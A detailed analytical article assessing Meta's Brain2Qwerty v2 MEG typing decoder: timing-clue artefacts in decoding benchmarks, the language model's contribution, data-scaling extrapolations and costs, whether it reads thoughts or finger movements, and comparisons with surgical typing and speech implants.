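The method cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word, and neighbouring windows share about 90 percent of their readings on average. If one window starts at 10.0 seconds and the next at 10.2, the second repeats most of the first, shifted by 0.2 seconds. A network that detects this shift can estimate how long the first word took to type, and so favour a short word like "the" over "tomorrow", which is very unlikely to be typed in 0.2 seconds.

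To measure the effect, the researchers trained the network on several kinds of input, including artificial signals with no brain activity, and tested it on the 50 most frequent words. Random guessing would be right 2 percent of the time.

| Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real MEG, all words of a sentence decoded together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signals with the same overlap | 22.0% |
| Only the time from each word to the next | 22.9% |
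| Real MEG, each word decoded separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signals without overlap | 5.8% |

The 9.5 percent for separate decoding indicates that the real recordings did contain information about the words, but the network learned an easier way to score well. The researchers found the same effect in 32 other listeners and in two other datasets. This explanation also fits the original study, where decoding words together brought no benefit in the only two of nine datasets that displayed every word for the same length of time.

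The same test gave a very different result for the first Brain2Qwerty, whose accuracy fell from 34.9 to 6.8 percent. The artificial signals therefore reproduced only about a tenth of its advantage over guessing. The time between two key presses is evidently a much weaker clue to a letter than the length of a spoken word is to the word.

Jayalath and Parker Jones did not test Brain2Qwerty v2, but they point out that it doesn't use windows aligned with key presses. Such windows therefore can't have inflated its scores, though other things could have.

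If the experiment marks where typing begins and ends, the time between them roughly indicates how many characters the sentence has. This helps little in decoding an unfamiliar sentence. But if some training sentences also appeared in the test set, an LLM that had memorised them could use the length to help pick the right one.

*Myovox* shows how to check for memorisation. Six of its 400 test sentences also occurred in the training data, and leaving them out raised the word error rate only from 18.53 to 18.75 percent. When the LLM was free to write anything, it never produced a correct sentence that was not among the candidates derived from the muscle signal. An LLM that was reproducing training sentences would have done so at least occasionally.

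### Testing the language model without the brain

The Oxford researchers also built a complete sentence decoder, and their tests of it come closer to separating the brain's contribution from the LLM's. They decoded each word separately to remove the timing clue. An LLM (Qwen3-8B) then helped choose the most plausible sequence of words.

Their main test used 100 short requests that a patient might make to hospital staff. The researchers assembled these sentences from one listener's MEG recordings of single words, so nobody had heard them as whole sentences. The decoder chose from 92 words and was given the number of words in each sentence and their timing. This test produced the word error rates of 65.6 percent with one recording per word and 36.6 percent with five. The decoder got 6.4 percent of the sentences entirely right with one recording per word and 26 percent with five. On another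 100 sentences with more varied content, the word error rates were higher, at 76.3 percent with one recording and 44.8 percent with five.

The researchers then removed or disrupted one source of information at a time, using the hospital requests and five recordings per word:

| Information used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Brain recordings without the LLM | 74.3% |
| LLM without brain recordings | 73.8% |
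| LLM with noise in place of the recordings | 97.1% |
| LLM with brain predictions assigned to the wrong words | 88.3% |
| LLM with the correct brain predictions | 36.6% |

The recordings and the LLM each get about a quarter of the words right on their own, but combined they get 63 percent right, more than the sum of the two. The recordings may leave several possible words, and the LLM can often pick the one that fits the sentence. Because so many words need both, the result can't be divided into fixed shares for each.

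Noise gives a much worse result than no brain input. The decoder processes the noise as if it were a brain signal, which pushes its output towards random words that the LLM can't fully correct. This is strong evidence that the 36.6 percent depends on the right recording, and that the LLM isn't simply generating likely requests.

However, the researchers helped the LLM a great deal by stating in its prompt that a patient was making a short request to hospital staff. With a generic prompt, the word error rate rose from 36.6 to 55.2 percent. A bedside device could legitimately use the hospital prompt, but a score obtained with it is a poor predictor of how well the decoder would handle ordinary conversation.

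The best balance between the two sources also depended on signal quality. The decoder's best weight for the LLM's score was three times as high with one recording per word as with five. Something similar is probably true of Brain2Qwerty v2, although its LLM has no explicit weight to adjust. For the worst volunteer, the decoded sentences probably depend less on the brain recording than they do for the best volunteer, and more on what the LLM has learned about how people usually write.

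Neither Meta's announcement nor the abstract by Zhang and colleagues mentions a test of Brain2Qwerty v2 with noise or mismatched recordings. Still, the LLM is very unlikely to reach 61 percent word accuracy without real information from the brain. On the more varied Oxford sentences, the LLM alone had a word error rate of 91.8 percent, even though it was given the number of words and a vocabulary of only 92. Brain2Qwerty's LLM can write any word, so guessing should be even harder, unless it had already been trained on the test sentences.

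Giving the system each volunteer's recordings in shuffled order would show whether its accuracy depends on the brain signal. If the word error rate rose to around 90 percent or more, the accuracy would have to come from the match between each recording and its sentence. An outside group could run this test once the recordings are public.

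## How much would more recordings improve it?

More recordings would very probably make Brain2Qwerty v2 more accurate, but the published results can't show how far the improvement would go. According to Zhang and colleagues, decoding accuracy "log-linearly improves with data volume". This means that each doubling of the training data adds about the same number of percentage points:

accuracy = a + b × log₂(hours of recordings)

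Here a is the accuracy the line gives for one hour, and b is the gain per doubling. Going from 45 to 90 hours helps as much as going from 10 to 20, but it takes 45 extra hours of recording instead of 10.

Neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement gives values for a and b. *Text Without Typing* reports that the encoder's character error rate (CER) was roughly 50 percent with 20 hours of training data and roughly 25 percent with 90 hours, and that the researchers ran out of data before they saw a plateau.

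### Extending the line

Ninety hours is 4.5 times as much as 20, or 2.17 doublings. The error fell by 25 points, which is about 11.5 points per doubling:

CER = 50 − 11.5 × log₂(hours / 20)

If the line continued, the encoder's CER would be about 13 percent at 180 hours and 2 percent at 360. It would reach zero at about 405 hours and be negative at 500, which is impossible, so the line must flatten before then. The estimate depends heavily on the two readings. The Decoder gives the finished encoder's CER as 28 percent, and if that figure replaces 25, the line reaches zero at about 610 hours.

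With more recordings, the error rate would probably level off well above zero. The volunteers' own typing mistakes probably count as errors, as in the first study, but noise is a bigger problem. More training data helps a network learn which patterns to look for, but it doesn't make new recordings less noisy. Jayalath and Parker Jones nearly halved their word error rate by combining five recordings of each word, so noise in the single recordings must have caused many of the errors.

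Very different curves fit the two reported points. The table compares the straight line with a curve on which each doubling removes about 27 percent of the remaining errors, and with one that levels off at a CER of 15 percent. The 15 percent figure is only illustrative.

| Encoder's CER | 20 hours | 45 hours | 90 hours | 180 hours | 360 hours | 900 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50% | 37% | 25% | 13% | 2% | Impossible |
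| Same proportion per doubling | 50% | 34% | 25% | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| Levels off at 15% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 21% | 18% | 16% |

At 45 hours the three curves differ by only four points, which would be easy to miss with nine volunteers, so the recordings so far can't show which curve is right. At 360 hours the curves differ by 16 points.

The abstract also doesn't specify whether "decoding accuracy" means characters or words, and the two would not both rise in a straight line. If errors were spread randomly, the straight line in the table would mean that 10 percent of five-letter words had no wrong letters with 45 hours of recordings, 24 percent with 90 and 48 percent with 180. Gains in word accuracy could therefore grow for a while, even if the encoder's gains in character accuracy started to shrink.

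Meta writes that the remaining gap to surgical implants "could be further narrowed through data scaling alone", whereas according to the abstract it "could be partially bridged". These statements are compatible, since narrowing a gap doesn't mean closing it, but the evidence better supports the abstract's wording. Only the straight line brings the encoder close to error-free text, and it does so just before it predicts an impossible error rate below zero. In the post quoted by InfoQ, Tory Green of io.net goes further, concluding that the limit is labelled data and "not the fundamental difficulty of the problem". The error rate is still falling at 90 hours, which is consistent with Green's conclusion, but the results would look much the same if the curve were about to flatten.

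### More hours per person or more people?

*Text Without Typing* doesn't specify whether a 20-hour training set contains about two hours from each of the nine volunteers or all ten hours from two of them. The extrapolation to 405 hours could therefore mean recording the same nine people for 45 hours each, or about 40 people for ten hours each.

In the first study, Lévy and colleagues retrained the decoder on evenly sampled parts of the training data, so each volunteer presumably contributed less. The character error rate (CER) fell steadily as the amount of data grew, with a correlation of 0.93. The test left out the n-gram model, so the improvement came from the part of the decoder that processes the brain signal. But the correlation measures how closely the results follow a trend, not how large the gain is, and the study had only about an hour of recordings from each person.

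*Text Without Typing* reports that, for the second version, training on recordings from all nine volunteers instead of just one lowered the median volunteer's word error rate (WER) from 66.5 percent to 47.8 percent. The summary doesn't identify which stage of the system produced these figures, but the 47.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the complete system's mean of 39 percent.

Either of the simpler decoders fits the median of 47.8 percent better. The encoder alone has a mean WER of 55 percent, so its four weakest volunteers would have averaged at least 64 percent. The encoder with an n-gram model has a mean of 43 percent, so its four best would have averaged at most 37 percent. Both spreads are ordinary for nine people. The 19-point gain is therefore probably real, but it may not apply to the finished sentences, because the LLM could already make up for some of a weaker encoder's errors.

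Other people's recordings can help for two reasons. The volunteers all use the same keyboard layout and the same parts of the brain to control their fingers, so some signal patterns should be similar from person to person. Pooling also gives the network about 22,000 typed sentences instead of 2,400, from which it can learn more English. Some of the 19 points may come from learning more English rather than from shared brain patterns. Researchers could roughly test this by having everyone type the same sentences and comparing the gain, though they can't replace the sentences in the existing recordings with ones the network has already seen.

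A person's own recordings still seem to help much more than someone else's. Extending the straight line down to ten hours gives a CER of about 61 percent, and a decoder with that error rate would rarely get a third of the words right. Yet a decoder trained on ten hours from one person reached that level for the median volunteer. The most likely explanation is that the smaller training sets in the scaling test contained only an hour or two from each person. If so, the reported line mostly describes what happens when everyone records for longer, and adding new people could bring smaller gains.

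### Evidence from people reading and listening

A much larger study by King's group found a similar trend. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2024) combined nine datasets of people reading or listening to sentences, with 772 hours of EEG and MEG. Within each dataset, each doubling of the number of people used to train the decoder raised its accuracy by roughly the same amount, with no clear sign of levelling off.

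Across the nine datasets, however, hours per person predicted accuracy consistently but weakly, while total hours did not predict it consistently. d'Ascoli and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with a fixed budget should record a few people many times rather than many people briefly. The advice is sensible, but the datasets also differed in language, task and equipment, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recording each person for longer.

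A more serious problem is that this method's overlapping windows reveal the length of each word, so a network with more training data may simply get better at using those lengths. The scaling result for Brain2Qwerty v2 doesn't have this flaw.

*LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public dataset of long recordings from one person. Collected at the University of Oxford, it contains about 80 hours of MEG from a single listener, eight times as much as any comparable dataset outside the same project has for one person. The listener heard every Sherlock Holmes book, along with podcasts and sentences that cover a wide range of speech sounds. Analyses of an earlier release, with about 50 hours from the same person, found no plateau in decoding performance as the amount of data grew. A decoder for heard speech can therefore keep improving with far more than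 the ten hours that each Brain2Qwerty volunteer provided. Typing could behave differently, because finger movements produce a more distinctive signal and improvement might slow sooner.

For the listener with 80 hours of recordings, adding about 40 minutes from each of 32 other people improved accuracy on the podcasts and the specially designed sentences. On Sherlock Holmes, which makes up most of the dataset, the decoder did marginally better without the other people. Once someone has dozens of hours of recordings, short recordings from other people apparently add little for familiar material.

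### Would it work for someone new?

Mantegna and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether the 80-hour listener's recordings improve decoding for the other listeners, which matters more for a practical device. They adapted a network from Jayalath and Parker Jones's *MEG-XL* (2026), which had trained on about 300 hours of MEG from 800 people, to the 32 listeners. Including the 80-hour listener in this second round of training raised the others' top-10 accuracy, with 50 candidate words, by about 15 percentage points.

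The researchers then cut the training data from 40 minutes to 20 or 10 for some of the 32 people and found little loss. The result is promising, but the experiment could have missed a moderate loss because it tested the three amounts on different groups of only 10 to 12 people. Everyone contributed at least ten minutes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a person contributes none.

The timing clue could explain much of this success too. The network processes up to 50 overlapping windows together. The same laboratory described the flaw in this approach only a month later, and it also affected the results from these 32 listeners. The overlap between windows depends on the audio, not the listener's brain, so a network that learned to recognise words by their length from 80 hours of recordings could do the same for anyone with very little adaptation. Repeating the experiment with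 each word decoded separately would show how much of the 15-point gain remains.

Surgical recordings offer some independent evidence. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a decoder trained jointly on the two largest speech datasets recorded with electrodes inside the cortex. It matched or outperformed decoders trained on one person. It also adapted to new people with brief additional training, or with only a linear transform, which reweights the incoming signals. Different people's brains therefore have enough in common for a decoder to transfer, at least when the signal is good. Transfer may be harder with MEG because head position and the folding of the cortex change how the same activity appears at the sensors.

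There are no published results on how well Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes sentences from a person whose recordings were not in its training data. The researchers could test this with their existing recordings by training on eight volunteers, decoding the ninth, and repeating this for each volunteer. They could then add the ninth person's recordings to the training data an hour at a time to see how quickly accuracy improves.

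The system would probably need some adaptation for a new person, because the first version had a layer with separate settings for each volunteer and would have none for a newcomer. Lévy and colleagues say robust generalisation across people is one possible way to help patients who can't type at all, since those patients can't provide the labelled examples the system learns from.

### Better use of the same recordings

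A decoder can also be improved without new recordings. Yang and Duan raised the average top-10 accuracy for the 80-hour listener from the published 47.2 percent to 64.1 percent. Correcting two faults in the released code added 7.2 points. One fault left dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, on during testing. A better method of choosing a word from the network's output added almost four points, and a language model added 0.1. The remaining 5.8 points came from other differences between their set-up and the published one.

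The total gain of 17 points is slightly larger than the gain the 32 listeners got from someone else's 80 hours, but it has limits. Results on the test data influenced some of Yang and Duan's design choices, which tends to make a score higher than it would be on new data. Their network also processes overlapping windows together. The new method of choosing words put the right word among the ten candidates more often but left the accuracy of the first guess almost unchanged, so it would be of little benefit to a person using a decoder to communicate.

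Still, a large part of a published decoder's error can come from its software. A scaling curve describes one design, and a better design can shift the curve or change its slope. Meta's phrase "data scaling alone" therefore probably overstates the benefit of more data and understates that of the alternatives.

### What the recordings would cost

Extending the dataset from 90 to 405 hours would be cheap for a company like Meta. At the first study's rate of 12 euros an hour, paying volunteers for the additional 315 hours would cost about 3,800 euros. One scanner recording for six hours a day could finish in 53 working days. Wolfenstein (2025), in *Metas Brain2Qwerty与Meta AI*, puts the price of an MEG scanner at up to 2 million dollars. Spread over ten years at 1,000 hours a year, that is 200 dollars an hour, or 63,000 dollars for the 315 hours. Staff, liquid helium and the shielded room would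 add to this, but Meta has a 5-million-dollar fund for open brain datasets, so money is unlikely to prevent the researchers from finding out where the improvement departs from a straight line.

If the gains remain logarithmic, each doubling of the recording time will bring the same improvement at best. The next doubling requires 90 more hours, the one after that 180, and the third 360.

If the extrapolation depends on recording each volunteer for longer, 405 hours means 45 hours in the scanner per person. Mantegna and colleagues call 80 hours per user impractical and suggest that even 40 minutes may be too much for patients. A large shared dataset could spare patients most of that time if what the system learns from other people's brains also applies to theirs.

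## Does it read thoughts or finger movements?

Much of the press coverage presented Brain2Qwerty as reading thoughts. Articles on the second version include Mirchandani's *Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 turns thoughts into text* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Brain2Qwerty v2 That Converts Thoughts Into Text Without Surgery* (2026). Road to VR put telepathy in its headline, and InfoQ wrote that the system can "decode sentences from thoughts". The first version had similar coverage, such as Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech* and *Reading Minds, No Brain Implant Required*.

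In both studies, volunteers read or heard a sentence and then physically typed it. The decoder received only the brain signals recorded during the typing. Because the researchers supplied the sentences, neither study tested whether the system can pick up something a person came up with and kept private.

Some of the articles are more accurate than their headlines. Road to VR says the volunteers were "actively typing", and Live Science explains that the decoder's mistakes point to motor signals. *Text Without Typing* asks readers to imagine replacing the keyboard with a device that "reads your intentions", but goes on to describe nine people typing. The Next Web describes the system accurately: "Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain". Neither Meta's announcement nor the paper's abstract claims that the system reads thoughts. The abstract refers to "the production of natural sentences".

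Besides moving their fingers, someone who types a remembered sentence has to keep it in mind, find the next word and work out how to spell it. The sensors may pick up some of this brain activity along with the movement signals, and the decoder could use any of it.

### The evidence for finger movements

In the first study, the signal was most informative around the moment of the key press. Lévy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the left hand from the right, and these did best 40 milliseconds after the press. Similar classifiers trained to identify the typed character peaked at about the same time, at 22 percent accuracy with MEG, compared with 14 percent for always guessing the most common character.

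People choose a letter before they press its key, so a decoder that relied mainly on that choice should do best before the press. The later peak suggests that the movement itself matters more. The feel of the key may also contribute, since touch signals from the fingertips take only about 20 milliseconds to reach the cortex.

The decoder's mistakes also follow the layout of the keyboard, with wrong letters tending to be close to the right key. The preprint reports a correlation of 0.73 between the distance between two keys and how often the decoder confused them. If confusions become rarer with distance, the correlation should be negative, so the researchers presumably measured closeness or left out the sign. The p-value of 0.02 implies only about ten data points, which are probably averages over many pairs of keys. The correlation therefore describes a general trend and doesn't show how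 well distance predicts any single mistake.

The sentence "las teorías reducen los números" illustrates the trend and its exceptions. Before the n-gram model's corrections, the decoder had five letters wrong. It replaced t with g, u with i, and i with l, each a nearby key typed by the same hand. But it also replaced two r's, which the left hand types, with o and i, which the right hand types. The transformer had processed the whole sentence by then, so context may have caused some of these errors. Context could also produce errors that only look like finger confusions, because u, i and o are neighbouring keys and all vowels.

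Another analysis avoids this problem by using only the convolutional module, which processes each key press separately. Lévy and colleagues applied K-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a chosen number of groups by similarity, to the module's internal representations of the keys. With two groups, it separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys perfectly, and the groups still matched the keyboard layout when there were as many as ten. The training labels gave the letter for each window but not the hand that typed it or the key's location, so the network must have learned this arrangement from the brain signals.

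The Decoder, citing the paper, reports that the measurable activity in the second version comes mainly from the motor cortex, which controls finger movements. This is expected, because the task and the type of scanner are nearly the same as in the first study. However, MEG can't locate activity very precisely, so some of it may come from the area that processes touch, which is right next to the motor cortex. The word "mainly" also allows for contributions from other areas.

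Jayalath and Parker Jones checked the timing of the key presses and found that it reveals very little about the letters, so timing is not a plausible alternative explanation.

### What the brain does before a key press

In *From Thought to Action*, a companion to the first study, Zhang, Lévy and colleagues (2025) analysed the same recordings to trace how a sentence becomes a series of key presses. They looked for four levels of language in the brain signal: letters, syllables, words, and the context of the sentence so far.

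The researchers turned the three higher levels into vectors. The syllable vectors reflect spelling, and the word vectors reflect how people use each word. The context vectors came from GPT-2, an early large language model, given the sentence up to and including the current word. The researchers then trained a linear decoder for each moment before and after a word began. It predicted the vectors or the letter using only weighted sums of the sensor readings. They trained separate decoders for each volunteer and tested them on sentences outside the training data.

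Before a volunteer typed a word, information about it appeared in order from the highest level to the lowest: the context, the word, its syllables and then its letters. The order was consistent across volunteers, with a correlation of −0.77 between a feature's level and the time at which its score reached half of its maximum. The first syllable was detectable 520 milliseconds before the volunteer began typing the word, and the first letter 220 milliseconds before. After the word ended, the letters faded first and the context last.

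| Level | Best score | How long information about it was detectable | How long one decoder kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 8.1 points above chance | 1.1 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| Syllable | Correlation of 0.10 | 1.4 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
| Word | Correlation of 0.17 | 2.8 seconds | 0.36 seconds |
| Context | Correlation of 0.13 | 3 seconds | 0.78 seconds |

The last two columns differ because the brain's pattern for an item keeps changing. When someone types "train", the pattern for the "a" is different just before they type it and just after. A decoder trained at one moment therefore fails a few hundred milliseconds later, even though the information is still there. The researchers call this a dynamic code and suggest that it prevents neighbouring letters from interfering with each other. They could detect up to five successive letters at a single moment in the MEG recording.

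The companion study's timings also suggest that the volunteers typed much faster than the 152 characters a minute reported in the Brain2Qwerty preprint. They took 0.8 seconds per word on average, or roughly 150 milliseconds per letter, which is around 400 characters a minute. The preprint's own figures of about 38 characters and 5.7 seconds of typing per sentence give the same pace. At that speed, each half-second window in the first version would have contained about three key presses, so the decoder had to separate heavily overlapping signals.

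### Does this mean the decoder reads language?

The companion study is good evidence that the recordings contain information about more than the current movement, but weaker evidence that they contain information about meaning. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to only about 3 percent of the variation in the word vectors, far too little to identify a word. Part of this small effect may come from how the researchers built their sentences.

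Nearly every noun in the 128 sentences follows a determiner such as "la" or "los", so the finger movements for typing "los" indicate that a noun is probably next. Because nouns have different word vectors from verbs and determiners, a linear decoder can predict something about the next word without detecting any preparation for it. Testing on new sentences doesn't remove this clue, because they follow the same pattern. Context vectors also change slowly from one word to the next, which makes them predictable earlier and may exaggerate the order of the levels.

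The order has independent support. The companion study cites recordings of single neurons in people who were speaking, in which several levels of language also became active in a specific sequence. But volunteers in the typing study had memorised each sentence only seconds before typing it, so early information about a word could come from holding it in memory instead of planning to type it.

Early information about letters may come from movement planning rather than language. Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Prepares For Action* describes a 2019 study in which volunteers learned sequences of finger presses and reproduced them in an MEG scanner. The researchers found patterns for the upcoming presses while the volunteers were still preparing to move. The task involved no words, so the brain must have been preparing movements. A typist's brain could be doing the same before the next few keys.

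In the companion study, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their letter signals represent abstract letters or movements on a particular keyboard. Testing people who are fluent in two keyboard layouts could distinguish between these possibilities. If a decoder trained on one layout still recognised an "a" typed with a different finger on the other, it would have to be using something other than the finger movement.

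Even if abstract letters and meanings were clearly present in the recordings, Brain2Qwerty wouldn't necessarily use them. The companion study used separate, simple decoders, each built to detect one kind of information. Brain2Qwerty learns whatever helps it predict the text, and finger movements provide a much stronger signal. The second version's word vectors don't show whether it uses meaning, because the aligner could derive them from finger movements alone.

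### What typing errors can reveal

Typing errors are useful for telling whether a system decodes thoughts or finger movements, because the movement doesn't match the intended letter. If someone means to type n but presses m, a system that decodes movements should produce m, while one that decodes intentions should produce n.

The first version's error rate was 65 percent for mistyped characters and 38 percent for correctly typed ones. Sentence context could have influenced these rates, so Lévy and colleagues repeated the analysis with the convolutional module alone. The gap was smaller but still clear, at 71 percent compared with 52 percent.

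The preprint gives two interpretations of this. Its results section suggests that decoding gets worse when a movement goes wrong, while its abstract presents the errors as a sign that decoding "also involves higher-level cognitive factors". Both are possible. A clumsy movement produces an unusual signal, which will be harder for a network trained mostly on correct key presses to recognise. The brain's response to noticing a mistake could also obscure the movement signal.

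A simpler explanation is the scoring, which counts the intended letter as the right answer. A perfect decoder of finger movements would get every mistyped character wrong, so a movement decoder should show some increase in errors.

More surprisingly, the convolutional module produced the intended letter for 29 percent of the mistyped characters. Confusion between neighbouring keys would not easily explain this. A key in the middle of the keyboard has six neighbours, and even if all the module's errors on correctly typed characters were spread evenly among them, each would be produced only about 9 percent of the time. The brain signal may therefore still have carried the intended letter when the finger went to the wrong key.

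But there are less interesting explanations. If a volunteer swaps two letters, they still press each intended key within the same window, only about 150 milliseconds too early or too late. The decoder also guesses common letters disproportionately often. And if a whole hand rests one key too far to the left, as it probably did for "ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis", the decoder can identify the intended letters from the movements alone.

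The result would be much easier to interpret with a count of how often the decoder produced the key the volunteer actually pressed. If the decoder produced the pressed key far more often than the intended one, movement would be the better explanation. An outside group could do this count with the first study's open dataset, leaving out errors from swapped letters and shifted hands.

### Decoding language without movement

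Other experiments have decoded language from people who kept still. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* divides the field into articulated speech, inner speech (imagining words without trying to produce them) and perceived language, which includes listening and reading. These conditions involve different brain activity, so success with one doesn't imply success with another.

When a person listens to speech, the experimenter knows exactly what they heard and when, but the signal is hard to decode. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, argue that exact words and speech sounds are difficult to recover from such noisy recordings. Their method therefore predicts the meaning of a whole sentence from MEG and then turns that prediction into text. Brain2Qwerty can instead start with individual characters, because each is typed with its own finger movement.

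The 2023 functional MRI decoder from the University of Texas comes closer to what people usually mean by reading thoughts. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, volunteers imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the decoder's output. The decoder could recover most of its word sequences from either of two areas outside the motor cortex, one towards the back of the brain and one at the front. But the researchers already knew the five stories, and picking one of them is much easier than transcribing an unknown thought.

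Inner speech is difficult to study because researchers can't verify which words went through someone's head, or when, so they lack the correct answers needed to train a decoder. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) notes that a large, labelled dataset of inner monologue would be ideal and proposes silent reading as a substitute. Researchers know which words are being read, so they can label the recordings, but the reader isn't coming up with those words.

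The best evidence on inner speech comes from implants, and it complicates the argument about the motor cortex. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) reports recordings from four participants with electrodes in that region. The researchers decoded imagined sentences in real time and found that brain activity during inner speech closely resembled activity during attempted speech. A signal from the motor cortex can therefore reflect words that a person is only imagining. The researchers also found a "motor-intent" dimension, a component of the activity that distinguishes attempted speech from inner speech.

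*A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that represents attempted and imagined speech in similar ways, so what it learns from one carries over to the other. Something similar may be possible for imagined typing, which would matter for people who cannot move. But these results come from surgically implanted electrodes, and MEG might not detect the weaker brain activity of an imagined movement.

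### Movement, inner speech and thought

A prepared movement, inner speech and an unexpressed thought differ in how close they are to action. A prepared movement is a physical action someone has planned but not yet made, such as a typist's next keystroke. In inner speech, someone thinks in words without trying to say or type them. An unexpressed thought may have no words. For example, someone can realise they have left the oven on before forming a sentence about it.

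*Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) describes the brain's language network as distinct from both movement control and reasoning. A system that decodes movements could therefore work well without access to a person's reasoning.

| Brain activity | Example | Has Brain2Qwerty decoded it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executed movement | Pressing the keys for "train" | Yes, in both studies |
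| Prepared movement | Being about to press "t" | Probably part of the signal it uses, but no separate test |
| Inner speech | Silently saying "the train leaves at noon" | Not tested |
| Unexpressed thought | Wondering whether there is time to catch the train | Not tested |

Brain2Qwerty has been shown to decode sentences as people physically type them, mainly from brain activity related to finger movements. The recordings probably also include some preparation for the next key presses, because both versions receive some of the signal from before each press. Volunteers may also have said the sentences silently as they typed, but the experiments can't separate this inner speech from the typing movements.

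The pause before typing would provide a more direct test. In both studies, the volunteers briefly held a complete sentence in mind before typing it. The second version doesn't need key-press times, so researchers could run it on the signal from the pause and compare the output with the sentence the person was remembering. Failure would not prove much, because the system has learned only from typing. But if it recovered the sentence while the person's hands were still, that would be the first evidence that it can decode language before someone types it.

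## How does it compare with surgical brain implants?

The best implants are far more accurate. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, published by Justin Jude and colleagues in March 2026, describes the closest comparison, a system that lets paralysed people type by trying to move their fingers. Like Brain2Qwerty, it combines brain activity related to finger movements with an ordinary keyboard layout. The faster of its two users had a word error rate (WER) of 1.6 percent. Brain2Qwerty v2 has an average WER of 39 percent, and its best volunteer had 22 percent.

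### Typing with attempted finger movements

The study's two participants are known as T17 and T18. T17 is a 33-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. According to ScienceBlog's *The Brain That Learned to Type Again*, he depends on a ventilator, cannot speak and has lost control of almost all his muscles except those in his eyes. T18 is 48 and has a spinal cord injury in the neck, but can still speak. According to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026), both typed in their own homes.

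Neither man can press a key, so the researchers gave each key its own attempted finger movement. The user looks at a keyboard on a screen and tries to extend a finger upwards for a key in the top row, press it straight down for the middle row or curl it into the palm for the bottom row. His hands stay still as he does this. With ten fingers, there are 30 possible movements.

Surgeons placed six small 64-electrode arrays in each man's precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex involved in movement. T18 has arrays on both sides of the brain, while T17 has them only on the left, which still carried enough information about both hands for the decoder to work. The number of signal measurements in Jude and colleagues' dataset suggests that T17's decoder used only four of the six arrays. Two of the six are in a lower area more closely involved in speech, so they may have added little information about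 finger movements.

A recurrent neural network processes the signal step by step, keeping a running summary of what came before, and outputs a probability for each key every 20 milliseconds. The most likely key lights up on the screen. A 5-gram language model, simpler than the 9-gram model in the first Brain2Qwerty, turns the probabilities into text and updates it as the user types. In free typing, the system ends the trial once the network has output blanks for a while, which indicates that the user has stopped.

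*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* (Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues, 2026) reports that T18's decoder had an average character error rate (CER) of 10.2 percent over seven sessions before the language model's corrections, compared with 28 percent for Brain2Qwerty v2's encoder. This is probably the fairest comparison of the two brain signals, because neither figure includes a separate language model. It also explains why such a simple language model works so well with the implant, since errors are easier to spot when about nine letters in ten are right. Brain2Qwerty's encoder gets more than half of the words wrong, which leaves an n-gram model little reliable context.

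The keyboard layout helps too. ScienceBlog says that a decoder for imagined handwriting tends to confuse letters with similar shapes, such as a, e, o and u, which often produces another real word. If it reads "cat" as "cut", a language model has no misspelling to correct. Confusing neighbouring keys is less of a problem because the result, such as "traim" for "train", is easier to recognise as an error. Brain2Qwerty should benefit from this because its mistakes also tend to fall on nearby keys.

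T18's average speed rose from 34 to 91 characters a minute over the seven sessions, and his best was 110, or 22 words a minute. The decoder's accuracy stayed about the same, so Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that he was getting better at the task. Brain2Qwerty's volunteers couldn't learn this way because they never saw the decoded text. Nature Asia's *Developing a typing device for patients with paralysis* (2026) reports that T17 reached 47 characters a minute and that T18's top speed was 81 percent of an able-bodied person's typing speed on a smartphone.

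The implant needed as few as 30 calibration sentences, whereas each Brain2Qwerty volunteer typed about 2,400. The dataset lists 40 to 80 for each of T18's typing days, and recordings from earlier days presumably helped. Still, the implant reached a much lower error rate with a small fraction of the data, and its users couldn't move their fingers at all.

### From moving a cursor to decoding speech

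Early communication implants let users spell words by moving a cursor from letter to letter. The review *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* describes a person with a brainstem stroke who wrote emails this way at three correct characters a minute. In 2017, *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* reported 24 a minute for a woman with ALS who was answering questions in her own words. Another participant in that study averaged about 39 when copying set sentences. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* also reports this figure.

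Decoding the letters directly was much faster. In *High-performance brain-to-text communication via handwriting*, Willett, Avansino and colleagues (2021) worked with a man with a paralysed hand, who reached 90 characters a minute by imagining writing each letter with a pen. Lévy and colleagues cite a character error rate below 6 percent for the live text and below 1 percent after a language model corrected it offline.

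Implants that decode speech are faster still. In August 2023 two groups reported implants that decoded whole sentences as paralysed people tried to say them. Willett's group at Stanford reached 62 words a minute with a WER of 23.8 percent and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Edward Chang's group at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reached 78 words a minute with a median WER of 25 percent, using electrodes on the surface of the brain and a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Chang told Scientific American that it isn't yet clear whether decoding finger movements or speech is the better strategy. Finger movements are easier to decode, but speech areas may offer a faster and more direct route.

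A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) cut the error rate by a factor of ten. Their participant, a man with ALS, had a WER of 2.5 percent with the 125,000-word vocabulary. His WER was already about 10 percent on his second day of using the system, after about two hours of training in total.

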